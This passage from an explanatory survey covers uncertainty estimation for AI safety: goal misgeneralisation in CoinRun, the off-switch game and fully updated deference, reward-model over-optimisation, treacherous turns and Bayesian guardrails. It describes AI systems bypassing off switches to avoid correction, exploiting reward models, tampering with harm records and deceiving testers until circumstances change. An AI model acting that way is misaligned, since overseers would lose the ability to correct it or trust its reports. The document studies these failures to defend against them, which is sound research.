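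Michael Kirchhof, Gjergji Kasneci and Enkelejda Kasneci argued in a 2025 position paper that uncertainty quantification needs reassessment for such agents, and that the disputed distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty loses its meaning once a system can talk to its user. If a user asks an agent to book a flight to San José, she could mean the city in California or the one in Costa Rica. As with the glued coin, more training data would not settle which she means, but asking her would. Kirchhof and his co-authors want researchers to study uncertainty that comes from incomplete requests, how to reduce it by asking questions, and how to express it in words as well as numbers.

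Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the controller, the software that directs the agents by deciding which model or tool to use next and when to stop, should follow Bayesian decision theory, but that the models themselves need not. Papamarkou had led the 2024 defence of Bayesian deep learning, and his co-authors include three former Cambridge students, Foong, Li and Wilson. They now concede that it is unclear how useful Bayesian methods are inside language models, and that maintaining a full posterior over a large model's weights is infeasible.

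Their main example is a program that coordinates several agents to write code. The controller keeps a single probability, r, that the code will pass its tests, and treats each agent's message z as evidence:

new r(y) ∝ old r(y) × P(z | y)^α

Here y is either "pass" or "fail", and P(z | y) is how often that agent sends such a message in each case. The controller learns P(z | y) from past tasks. The exponent α sets how much to trust the agent.

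Suppose the code has a 60% chance of passing, and a reviewing agent approves it. In the past, that agent approved 90% of good code and 30% of bad code. With α = 1, the chance of passing rises to 0.54/(0.54 + 0.12), or 82%. If the controller asks the same agent again and it approves again, the formula gives 93%. But the second approval may only repeat the first, in which case the right answer is still 82%, which the formula gives if α is 0.5 for both messages.

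The controller then weighs the loss from gathering more evidence against the expected loss from a mistake. If running the full tests has a loss of 5 and releasing broken code has a loss of 100, the tests are worth running at an 18% chance of failure but not at 3%. If the controller had counted the repeated approval twice, it would have estimated the chance of failure at 7% and would have skipped tests with a loss of 10.

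Papamarkou and colleagues accept that simple prompting works well for short, low-stakes tasks, and that there is little evidence so far that an explicit Bayesian layer would do better. They also accept that reinforcement learning can produce good decisions without stated beliefs. But they argue that on longer tasks uncertainty accumulates, evidence from different agents becomes correlated, and fixed workflows are hard to design well. This is plausible, but they offer their examples as starting points rather than finished algorithms, so the claim still needs to be tested against a well-built ordinary system.

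The controller is also only as good as the evidence it receives, which might include an agent's own estimate of how likely it is to succeed. Papamarkou and colleagues cite recent work showing that such estimates can be systematically overconfident, and would correct them against actual results before using them. This is possible for code, which either passes its tests or fails, but much harder for advice or research, because nobody may find out for months whether the agent was right.

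## Uncertainty about goals

An agent's estimate of its chance of success assumes a definition of success. PILCO's designers fixed the target in advance, so its error bars did not include uncertainty about the goal.

Uncertainty about what will happen is different from uncertainty about what people want. A taxi driver may know about every traffic jam in the city without knowing which of two Station Roads the passenger means. He can find out by asking the passenger, but not by getting a better traffic forecast. The last premise of the safety argument, that the system has the objective its designers intended, depends on the second kind of uncertainty.

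### A competent agent with the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed how an agent can learn the wrong goal from correct rewards. Two of the researchers, Lauro Langosco and David Krueger, were at Cambridge. The team used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only way to score. In every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. The agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps and became good at the game.

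The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent generally ignored it and ran on to the right-hand end, still avoiding the obstacles. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal its designers did not intend. In training, the agent would have earned the same rewards whether its goal was "get the coin" or "go right", and "go right" appears easier to learn.

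Langosco and colleagues distinguish this failure from ordinary incompetence by comparing two explanations of a system's path. Either the system was heading for some goal, or it was following fixed reactions to whatever was in front of it. Goal misgeneralisation means the first explanation fits better but the reward is still low. In a small grid world, a path to the goal's former location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with about 7% for a path from a policy that got lost when its starting point changed.

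A score that looks like partial success can hide the problem. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A program that only cycled through three ways of moving right got it in 55.50%, because it often ran into the coin by accident.

The agent's value estimates were no better a guide to its goal. The agent consisted of two networks, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that predicted future reward. Over 950 images, the critic's predictions were highest near the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The two networks had learned different wrong goals. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the critic's prediction peaked just before the wall, but the actor ran through it all 114 times it got there.

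More varied training greatly reduced the problem, even when the coin was placed randomly in only 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicated the experiment, found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. However, someone has to realise that the coin's position matters before they can vary it.

Sometimes even a person can't tell what the right answer is. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Nothing in its training showed whether the goal was the colour or the shape.

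### Whether uncertainty estimates would have revealed it

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained a CoinRun agent with the coin always on the right, then ran it on 1,000 levels with the coin in random places. Whenever the agent's uncertainty passed a threshold, a second agent, standing in for a human supervisor, chose the next move. This second agent had been trained on levels with randomly placed coins.

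The first agent gives each possible move a probability, and the researchers tried five ways of turning these probabilities into a measure of uncertainty. All five improved on playing without help. But the agent mostly asked for help at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it encountered the coin in the middle of the level. Asking equally often but at random moments worked significantly better.

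This makes sense if the agent had learned to go right. A coin in the middle of the level wouldn't make such an agent more uncertain, because the coin doesn't affect which direction it moves. The measures reflected uncertainty about the next move, which was low until the agent reached the end of the level.

Trinh and colleagues then tried a program that detects unusual inputs. It barely beat the five measures when given the raw images. It did better when given the agent's internal representation of the images, but only about as well as asking at random, and its requests were not correlated with the appearance of the coin.

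To find out why, they trained two more programs on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. One saw the images, and asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other saw only the first agent's internal representation. It asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without, apparently because it had learned to ask near ledges. The researchers concluded that the first agent had no internal representation of the coin. If so, no uncertainty estimate calculated from that representation could have flagged the coin.

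These measures were easy to compute and came from a single agent, so the experiment doesn't rule out that an ensemble or a good posterior over goals might work better. But an ensemble would help only if some of its members learned to seek the coin, and they would all share the same bias towards "go right".

Armstrong and colleagues deliberately looked for rival goals. Their method used unlabelled images from 50 of the new levels to produce two reward functions that both fitted the training data but differed on the new levels. In effect, one rewarded reaching the right side and the other getting the coin. An agent that maximised the average of the two got the coin in 65.42% of levels. When a person chose between them after looking at two pictures, the figure rose to 71.70%. This is a company's test of its own proprietary algorithm on one game, but it suggests that the ambiguity could be detected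 and that a single answer from a person could remove most of it.

### Inductive ambiguity identification

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, had described the general problem the year Gal submitted his thesis. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) called it inductive ambiguity identification. They wanted systems to notice when the training data leave a case undetermined, and to ask a person about it only when necessary.

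As an example, Taylor and colleagues retell an old story about a neural network that the US army built to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. It did suspiciously well because all the pictures of Soviet tanks came from a sunny day and all the American ones from a cloudy day, so the network had learned to measure brightness. They tell the story as a parable, but the computer scientist Tom Dietterich told them of a similar case in his own laboratory, where a program identified bugs on microscope slides by the size of the air bubbles, which varied with the day each slide was made.

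A better system would notice that it had seen no Soviet tanks under cloud, and ask about them. Taylor and colleagues thought Bayesian methods could in principle do this, and cited Gal and Ghahramani's work on dropout as recent progress. A Bayesian classifier with a variable for how much brightness matters would become unsure when it should, as with a picture of a Soviet tank under cloud. But they wrote that "the trick is having the right variables" and computing the probabilities efficiently, and both are hard.

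The prior matters as much as the variables. Suppose a system considers two rules, one based on the type of tank and one on brightness. Both rules explain every training picture perfectly, so Bayes' rule leaves their odds where the prior put them. If the odds are even, the system gives a Soviet tank under cloud a 50% chance of being American. All of its uncertainty comes from disagreement between the rules, so it should ask. If the prior favours brightness by 1,000 to 1 because brightness is simpler, the system is 99.9% sure that the tank is American. A million more pictures from the same two days would not change these odds, as with the glued coin in the second room.

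If labels are correct 95% of the time, each picture of a Soviet tank under cloud, labelled as Soviet, multiplies the odds in favour of the tank rule by 19. Three of them turn odds of 1,000 to 1 against the rule into about 7 to 1 in its favour. Active learning, which includes the BALD method from Cambridge, is meant to choose pictures this informative. Taylor and colleagues objected that active learning usually assumes either a very simple set of rules or test data that resemble the training data. They also wanted a stronger guarantee than calibration, because being right 95% of the time is not enough where one error could be disastrous.

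One framework that offers such a guarantee is "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning. For each input, the program must either give an answer accurate to within a set margin or output "I don't know" and receive the label. A single answer outside the margin counts as failure. In the simplest version, the labels contain no noise and the program has a finite list of rules, one of which is correct. It answers only when all the rules that fit the data so far agree. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know", and the label it receives eliminates at least one rule. With 1,000 rules, it therefore outputs "I don't know" at most 999 times and never gives a wrong answer.

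All of this assumes that the true rule is on the list. If it isn't, the remaining rules can agree on a wrong answer and the program won't ask. In a talk about the agenda, MIRI (2017) names this as one of the main problems with KWIK, because any set of hypotheses that fits inside a program will leave out the actual universe. The talk proposes a weaker requirement, a "grain of truth":

Q(f) ≥ P(f) / k

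Here Q is the system's prior, P is the unknown correct prior, f is any rule and k is a constant. The system may be wrong about the odds, but it can't underestimate any rule's probability by more than a factor of k. So if Q gives an event a probability of 1 in a million, its probability under P is at most k in a million. With k = 10, a system that allows only risks it estimates at one in a million runs actual risks of at most 1 in 100,000. MIRI reported promising early results for some kinds of learning. The requirement still rules out a prior that gives the truth no probability.

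### The off-switch game

A system that flags an ambiguous case still has to accept the answer it gets. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a machine would have a reason to let people overrule it. They started from the worry that a machine with almost any fixed goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Their co-author Stuart Russell had expressed this worry as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

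In their game, a machine is considering an action whose value to a human, U, it doesn't know. The machine's aim is to get the best result for her. It has three options:

- Act at once, bypassing the off switch. The result is worth U.
- Switch itself off. The result is worth 0.
- Defer: announce the action and wait. The human either allows it, for a result of U, or switches the machine off, for 0.

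Suppose the machine assigns a 90% probability to the action being worth +10 and a 10% probability to it being worth −20. Acting is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average. If the machine leaves the switch alone and defers to a rational human who knows the action's value, she allows the action in the good case and stops it in the bad one. Deferring is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 on average, which is 2 more than acting.

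In general, the machine's incentive to defer to a rational human is the smaller of two quantities. One is the average loss she prevents by stopping bad actions, here 0.1 × 20 = 2. The other is the average gain she secures by allowing good ones, here 0.9 × 10 = 9. Neither can be negative, so deferring to her is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the machine gives some probability to both good and bad outcomes.

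The machine must treat the human's decision as evidence about U. If a random event such as lightning switched it off 10% of the time, waiting would be worth only 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, and bypassing the switch would be better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that a machine that can't learn more about its reward function should behave exactly as if the average reward function were certain, so its uncertainty makes no difference.

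Once the machine is sure that the action is worth +10, acting and deferring are both worth 10, so deferring has no advantage. If the human sometimes makes mistakes, a machine that is sure has a reason to bypass her. The last column below assumes she makes the wrong decision 10% of the time.

| Probability that the action is worth +10 | Acting | Deferring, no human errors | Deferring, 10% human errors |
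|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 7.9 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 1.00 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 |

With these payoffs, the machine should stop deferring to her once it is more than about 95% sure. That can be the right choice. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But a machine that is wrongly certain would also stop deferring.

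For a machine whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they derive a formula for the incentive Δ:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π is the probability that the human allows the action, and π′ is how fast it rises with U, averaged over the machine's beliefs. A correction is a human decision that goes against the machine's best guess. The first term grows with the machine's uncertainty and with how closely the human's decisions follow the value of the action. The second term is the machine's expected loss if the corrections were random. With a rational human and a mean of 7, the incentive is 1.1 when σ is 9 but only 0.12 when σ is 4.5, so halving the uncertainty removes about nine tenths of the incentive.

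Extra uncertainty would strengthen the machine's incentive to accept correction, but it makes the machine less useful. In simulations where the machine also received a noisy signal of the human's preferences, its value was highest when its uncertainty matched the true posterior, so calibration matters for goals as well as for facts. More uncertainty than that reduced the machine's value, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same result as a fine balance between a machine too certain to accept correction and one too uncertain to be of any use.

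### Fully updated deference

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the human's decision is the machine's only source of information about the goal. They acknowledged this as an important limitation, because a machine with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know, and then decide for itself.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, made this into a general objection, which he called the problem of fully updated deference. In the example above, suppose the machine can evade the switch and watch people until it knows the value of the action. It then acts in the good case and does nothing in the bad one, which is worth 9 minus the loss from delay. Deferring to a human who errs 10% of the time is worth 7.9, so evading the switch is better if the loss from delay is less than 1.1.

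If the machine learns the right goal, people come to little harm, but Yudkowsky worries that it will learn the wrong one. The designers have to write a rule that turns observations of people into a goal, and that rule may lead to a bad goal even after the machine has seen all the evidence. People would then want to switch the machine off and correct the rule, but the machine would calculate that it does better to finish learning and pursue the resulting goal. It can foresee this, so it has a reason to resist even while it is still uncertain.

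Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) put the objection to Russell and published both men's answers. (CHAI is the research centre that Russell founded at Berkeley, and "assistance games" are the wider family to which the off-switch game belongs.) Russell made three points about the switch:

- The machine in the objection becomes certain of a terrible goal, which could happen only if its prior gave zero probability to everything people really want. With a broad prior, it would keep converging on the right goal.
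- "Keep observing" is itself an action. If it is guaranteed to be harmless, nobody needs to stop it. If it isn't, perhaps because the machine is using scarce resources, the machine has a reason to ask first.
- A small error in the prior need not matter. If the machine ends up with a goal that still gives people 99.9% of the achievable value, they are probably far better off than they would be on their own.

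Yudkowsky replied that the machine would stop deferring while still uncertain, once the expected value of further evidence no longer justified the effort of gathering it. It would then act on the average of the goals it had not ruled out. He expects that average to be far from human values for any rule that anyone can currently write down.

Astral Codex Ten suggests that the disagreement comes down to whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of human goals that evidence can't correct. The coin examples suggest that it could. Russell's first point applies to Carl, whose prior ruled out a biased coin, and a designer can try to avoid a prior like that. But Anna had not deliberately ruled anything out, and her model still did not include the alternating pattern. A model of human goals is far more likely to omit something than a model of a coin.

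Russell's third point is true of errors measured by their results, but an error that looks small in the formula can still have large results. If a goal omits one of the 1,000 things people care about, a powerful optimiser may sacrifice that thing completely for small gains in the others, even if it is essential.

### When the prior or the code is wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that a small error can remove the incentive to defer. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the formal name for an assistance game.) In his example, a machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which value is right. In 10% of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the machine's formula give +54 instead of −50.

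The faulty machine values the risky action at 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human says, even if it correctly infers which case it is in. This leads to a loss of 50 with probability 0.05, or 2.5 on average. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, no strategy available to the human can make the game worth playing.

Carey then tried to repair the game:

1. He added an off switch that the machine may choose to obey. This changed nothing, because the faulty formula also values carrying on above stopping.
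2. He hard-wired the machine to obey the switch. The human could now order the safe action, and shut the machine down if it took the risky path. This is worth 1 when the machine works and 0 when it doesn't, or 0.9 on average.
3. He gave the machine a path around the switch. The faulty machine took it, and the game was again a losing one.
4. He paid the machine a large reward for shutting down. Machines that worked properly now shut down too, so they achieved nothing.
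5. He paid the machine exactly what it would have earned by carrying on. This worked if avoiding the switch meant a small loss, and failed if it brought even a small gain.

The theorems about deferring assume a correct posterior, so they don't apply to the faulty machine. An error in the prior would have the same effect as the sign error. Carey concludes that an off switch should rely on a small module that people can verify, because the switch is a last resort for when other parts of the system have gone wrong. Mechanical engineers and programmers likewise rarely let a safety device depend on the machinery it guards.

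Later work has made the conditions more precise. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a machine in an assistance game obeys shutdown requests under four conditions. Two of them are that the human never requests shutdown when it isn't needed and that the machine knows everything the human has observed. The second is demanding, since people may well request shutdown because they have seen something the machine has not.

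*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a negative result for machines that are uncertain about the state of the world but have a fixed reward function. In its setting, a machine gets zero reward forever once it is off, while its reward function mistakenly gives small positive rewards to states that people consider catastrophic. Such a machine can earn more by staying on even if its beliefs about whether a catastrophe is happening are perfectly calibrated, because the error is in its goal.

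### Reward models

Developers of language models meet a practical version of this problem. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so they train a reward model, a network that learns from human judgements to score another model's outputs. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns scores r that predict their choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%, and with a two-point lead it is 88%. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers with high scores.

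The reward model only estimates what people want, and optimisation favours answers that it overrates. Suppose 1,000 answers are equally good, and the reward model scores each with an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The top-scoring answer will be overrated by about 3.2 points on average, compared with about 1.8 if there were 16 answers. Unlike a self-driving car, which meets unfamiliar situations by chance, a language model is pushed towards its reward model's errors by training.

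Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect, which researchers call over-optimisation, in 2022. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones on its judgements. As they optimised answers against a small model, its score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

An error bar on the reward might help, because a developer could penalise answers whose scores are uncertain, but the first results were discouraging. In 2022 Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving trained an ensemble of reward models for text summaries. Each member started from the same pretrained language model, with a different random final layer and a resampled set of human comparisons. Using the members' disagreement to choose which comparisons people should label next did no better than choosing at random. The ensemble's average predictions were well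 calibrated, but its disagreement was only weakly correlated with its errors. Gleave and Irving suspected that members built from one pretrained model were too similar.

Thomas Coste, Usman Anwar and David Krueger at Cambridge, with Robert Kirk, got much better results in 2023. They trained five reward models with different random seeds and tried combining the scores cautiously in two ways, either by taking the lowest score or by subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. The table shows both methods applied to three invented answers, with half the variance subtracted in the second.

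| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 6, 7, 6, 5 | 6.0 | 5 | 5.8 |
| B | 10, 9, 10, 2, 9 | 8.0 | 2 | 3.4 |
| C | 9, 9, 9, 8, 9 | 8.8 | 8 | 8.7 |

Between A and B, the mean favours B, but both cautious rules favour A because one reward model strongly objects to B.

Like Gao and his co-authors, Coste and his colleagues used a larger reward model as the judge, and in some tests they also corrupted a quarter of the training labels. When they picked the best of many sampled answers, the cautious rules almost eliminated over-optimisation and improved the final score by up to 70%. With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules always reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the original language model prevented it. These are strong results, but the judge was a neural network, and the smaller reward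 models may have matched its scores more closely than they would have matched human preferences.

If Answer C is a bad answer that all five models overrate, every rule in the table still selects it. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, mostly at Google, found real cases of this kind of shared error in 2023. They built some ensembles from reward models that shared one pretrained model, and others from reward models that were each pretrained separately, from five different random seeds. Both kinds did better than a single reward model, and separate pretraining did better than shared pretraining, as Gleave and Irving had suspected.

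Neither kind of ensemble stopped the language model from exploiting errors that all its members shared. Models trained to be helpful wrote more and more of their answers as lists. Models trained to summarise accurately wrote shorter summaries with fewer specific details, which left less to get wrong. The reward models had all learned the same shortcuts from the same human comparisons, so their scores agreed and the ensemble's uncertainty estimate was low. CoinRun agents that had all learned to move right would agree in the same way.

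Developers can get new information about what people want by repeating the whole process, collecting fresh comparisons of the improved model's answers and training a new reward model on them. Lorenz Wolf, Robert Kirk and Mirco Musolesi studied this approach in a 2025 paper. Over-optimisation tended to decrease from one round to the next, because the new comparisons covered answers that the previous reward model had misjudged. But the gains shrank with each round, and a language model that had over-optimised early often failed to recover unless the researchers restarted training from the original model.

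Zhenghao Xu and colleagues applied deferral to the training process. Their reward model judged the pairs of answers it was confident about and passed uncertain pairs to a stronger language model, which was more reliable on unfamiliar answers but needed much more computation. For the same number of calls to the stronger model, choosing pairs by uncertainty was significantly more accurate than choosing them at random, whereas the CoinRun agent's requests for help had not outperformed random ones. But a pair that the reward model misjudges with confidence never reaches the stronger model, and if both models are biased towards lists, passing it on wouldn't help.

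## Deception and the limits of confidence

Passing an uncertain case to a stronger model helps only if that model reports what it actually predicts. The last premise of the safety argument requires honest reports as well as the right objective, and good calibration doesn't guarantee them. A system deceives somebody when it serves its own aim by leading them to a false belief that it does not hold. For a program, a belief here means the prediction that guides its behaviour, which can differ from the one it displays.

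Posterior uncertainty may still help against deception. Some researchers have designed systems that act only when every plausible theory implies that the action is safe. The theories considered include ones in which an apparently honest system is about to cause harm. The guarantees for these designs depend on assumptions that are very hard to meet in practice.

### Being right, being calibrated and being honest

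A statement is right if it matches the world. A person is calibrated if her stated confidence matches how often she is right, and honest if she says what she believes. Three imaginary art experts each have only one of these qualities. Each examines a long series of paintings, half of them forgeries.

| Expert | What she believes | What she says | Quality she has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | The truth, with certainty | The correct verdict, but with only 60% confidence, so that clients pay for more tests | Right |
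| Ellen | The truth, with certainty | "50% likely to be genuine" about every painting, so that she can buy the genuine ones cheaply | Calibrated |
| Fay | A verdict she is 99% sure of, though only 60% of her verdicts are correct | Exactly what she believes | Honest |

Ellen deceives every client, yet her calibration error is zero because half the paintings she rates at 50% are genuine. Her Brier score is 0.25, which is poor for someone who knows the answer. But an honest beginner who can't tell a forgery from an original would get the same score, so a client can't tell from the score that Ellen is lying.

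Paying Ellen by her Brier score might not make her honest either. A proper scoring rule rewards honest reports only if the forecaster has no other stake in what people do with them. If each point of penalty costs her £1,000, saying 50% costs her £250 per painting. She will still lie about any painting if the lie lets her buy it for at least £250 less.

A well-calibrated adviser can also lie. Suppose she makes 1,000 claims with 99% confidence, and 990 are true. She is perfectly calibrated whether the other ten were honest mistakes or lies about the ten matters in which she had money at stake.

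Semantic entropy similarly cannot distinguish a consistent lie from a consistent truth, since it is zero for both. A rule that releases only low-entropy answers could therefore favour the lie. Suppose a model's internal state implies a 60% chance that a product is safe. If its answers reflected that, about 60% would be "safe" and 40% "unsafe", with an entropy of 0.97 bits. But if training has rewarded the model for reassuring customers, it may answer "safe" every time, with an entropy of zero.

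### Two explanations that fit equally well

Suppose testers hold a million conversations with an assistant and find every answer honest. The assistant may be honest, or it may be honest only until circumstances change, for example until it controls a payment system. Abram Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) calls such a change in behavior a treacherous turn, whether or not the system intends to deceive anyone.

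If no test included the changed circumstances, both hypotheses give the results D the same probability. As with the two rules for telling tanks apart, Bayes' rule then leaves their odds where the prior put them:

P(honest until a change | D) / P(honest | D) = P(honest until a change) / P(honest)

The tank case was easier to test, because somebody could photograph a Soviet tank on a cloudy day. To test the assistant, people would have to give it a real payment system or an imitation it couldn't distinguish from a real one.

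An ensemble would help if it contained both honest networks and networks that are honest only until circumstances change. Its members would agree throughout testing and disagree after the change, so a rule to stop on disagreement would work. Whether both kinds are present depends on how training runs vary. If each run independently has a 50% chance of producing the second kind, five runs produce a mixture about 94% of the time. If the chance is 99%, they produce a mixture only about 5% of the time. In the other 95%, all five members have the same fault, and if the same change triggers it, they may all give the same deceptive answer.

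Real training runs are not independent in this sense, because they share data and rewards. If human judges reward a certain kind of false reassurance, every member can learn to give it, just as reward models trained on the same comparisons all learned to overrate lists.

An exact posterior has an advantage over an ensemble here because it includes every hypothesis with nonzero prior weight, even if no training run finds it.

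### Acting only where plausible models agree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, used this property to design a program that learns to imitate a particular person. Earlier theory assumed that the world restarts after each attempt, as if a driving program got a new car after every crash. Cohen and colleagues wanted guarantees for a world that never restarts, where one mistake can change everything that follows.

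Their program has a posterior over models of the person. At each step, it does the following:

1. Rank the models by posterior probability. Keep a model if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the models ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designers choose.
2. For each possible action, find the lowest probability that any remaining model gives it.
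3. Take each action with that lowest probability.
4. Use whatever probability is left over to ask the person to act instead, and learn from what she does.

Suppose two models of a driver remain. One predicts that she will brake with 90% probability and steer with 10%, and the other gives 70% and 30%. The program brakes with 70% probability, steers with 10%, and asks her with the remaining 20% probability.

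The rule also protects against a model that predicts perfectly until a false prediction would do serious damage. Suppose the true model predicts that the driver will certainly brake at a junction, and a treacherous model predicts that she will certainly accelerate. The lowest probability the models give to each action is zero, so the program always asks her. She brakes, which rules out the treacherous model before the program has acted on it.

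Let w be the prior probability of the true model. Cohen and his co-authors proved three main results:

- The true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w.
- The sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, over all time, is on average at most |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12), where |A| is the number of possible actions. Since this is finite, the program must ask less and less often.
- As long as the true model stays in the set, an event that would be sufficiently unlikely with the person in charge is also unlikely with the program in charge. This requires that the world respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it.

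A simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients illustrates the method. The program had about half a million models of the agent's taste, and clients quit if the recommendations clearly stopped matching what they wanted. No client quit in 20 runs of 32,768 steps each. The program asked for help an average of 487 times per run, or about 4% of the times a client needed a recommendation.

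The proven bounds are much weaker than this performance. If w is 0.001, α is 0.00001 and there are two actions, the true model stays in the set with at least 99% probability. But the bound on the number of times the program asks is about 5 × 10¹⁹, so the program could ask at every step for as long as anyone could run it and still stay within the bound. With these numbers, the bound on harm is uninformative even for a single step, unless the person's own chance of causing the harm is below 1 in 10¹·⁰⁰⁰·⁰⁰⁰.

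Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on w a weakness and don't know whether better bounds are possible. They suggest starting with a period in which the person always acts. If half the models confidently predict one action and half another, observing the person's action once nearly doubles the true model's weight. Ten such observations would raise it from 0.001 to about 0.5.

### How many questions it would take

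Online discussion of Cohen's post about the result, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, focused on how often the program would have to ask. One commenter described a hard case with many equally probable models, only one of them true. If each false model is wrong about a different decision, the program has to ask about every one of them. The number of questions then grows with the weight of the treacherous models relative to the true one. If the true model takes 100 more bits to describe than a treacherous one, that ratio could be about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰.

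Cohen expected the true model to be simpler than a treacherous one, because a treacherous model has to compute both the truth and when to depart from it. He added that some moments offer far more opportunity for harm than others, so many treacherous models would err at the same moments, and a single question could eliminate them all.

The commenter replied that a whole can be simpler than its part, because a short program can generate a longer one and then run it. A treacherous model might therefore be a short program that works out a detailed model of the person. The commenter also expected competent treacherous models to avoid moments when disagreement would trigger a question. Nobody settled the argument, and it seems hard to settle without knowing what such models look like.

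Another participant sketched a rule for a simpler case with two possible actions and no randomness. Let ε be the maximum total prior weight of the treacherous models, and δ the minimum prior weight of the true model. The program answers only if the models that favour one action outweigh the others by more than ε, because the treacherous models don't have enough weight to produce that margin. It then needs to ask roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions. With ε at 0.001 and δ at 0.0001, that is on the order of 20. If ε/δ is 2¹⁰⁰, the number of questions is still far too large to be practical.

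### Judging actions by the most pessimistic plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies the same caution to a guardrail, a program that checks an agent's proposed actions. The guardrail calculates the probability of harm under each plausible theory of the world and blocks the action if the highest of these probabilities exceeds a limit. The table gives an example with three theories. The last column shows the figure to compare with α, which is each theory's posterior probability divided by the total posterior probability of that theory and all the more probable ones.

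| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm | Figure to compare with α |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 |

The ordinary Bayesian average is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.093. With a limit of 0.1, a guardrail that used the average would allow the action. The cautious rule uses 0.9 and blocks it, if α is at most 0.1. If α were 0.2, the rule would exclude theory C and its estimate would fall to 0.01, which is less cautious than the average.

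The guarantee depends on α being small enough. Let w now be the prior probability of the true theory, and δ the chance of failure the designers will accept. If α is less than δ × w, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the guardrail's estimate is never below the probability of harm under the true theory. For w = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.0005.

The proof uses the fact that one divided by the true theory's posterior never rises on average. The chance that this posterior ever falls to a twentieth of its prior is therefore at most 1 in 20. The result holds even if the source of the data changes, which matters for an agent whose actions change what it observes.

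The guardrail makes good use of hypotheses that the data cannot distinguish. Suppose theory C in the table is that the agent is honest until it controls the payment system. Good behaviour elsewhere never rules out C, so the guardrail can still block the agent from taking control of payments while letting it write reports, which are harmless under C.

The same reasoning can block harmless actions. A theory that past reports were harmless but the next will cause a disaster also fits all the past data. If it had enough prior weight, it would stop the agent from writing any more reports. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some simple theories may keep classifying safe actions as harmful no matter how much data there is. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour, but leave the problem open.

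They also consider an agent that tampers with the records of harm. One theory predicts when harm will occur, and another predicts when a record will show it. Both fit equally well while the records are accurate. Suppose the agent then disables a camera and damages something. If an empty record had a 1% chance under the theory about actual harm and a 100% chance under the theory about records, observing it multiplies the odds in favor of the theory about records by 100. A small enough α keeps both theories in the set until the first failure. If the theory about actual harm counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

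In their experiment, an agent chose repeatedly among ten actions with unknown rewards. A reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the episode, so the actions with the highest rewards were also the most dangerous. They ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps for each version of the guardrail.

With α close to zero, the cautious guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the Bayesian average, sometimes a little better or worse. The experiment gives no clear reason to prefer the cautious rule to the average, though it involved only 1,024 possible reward patterns and no deception.

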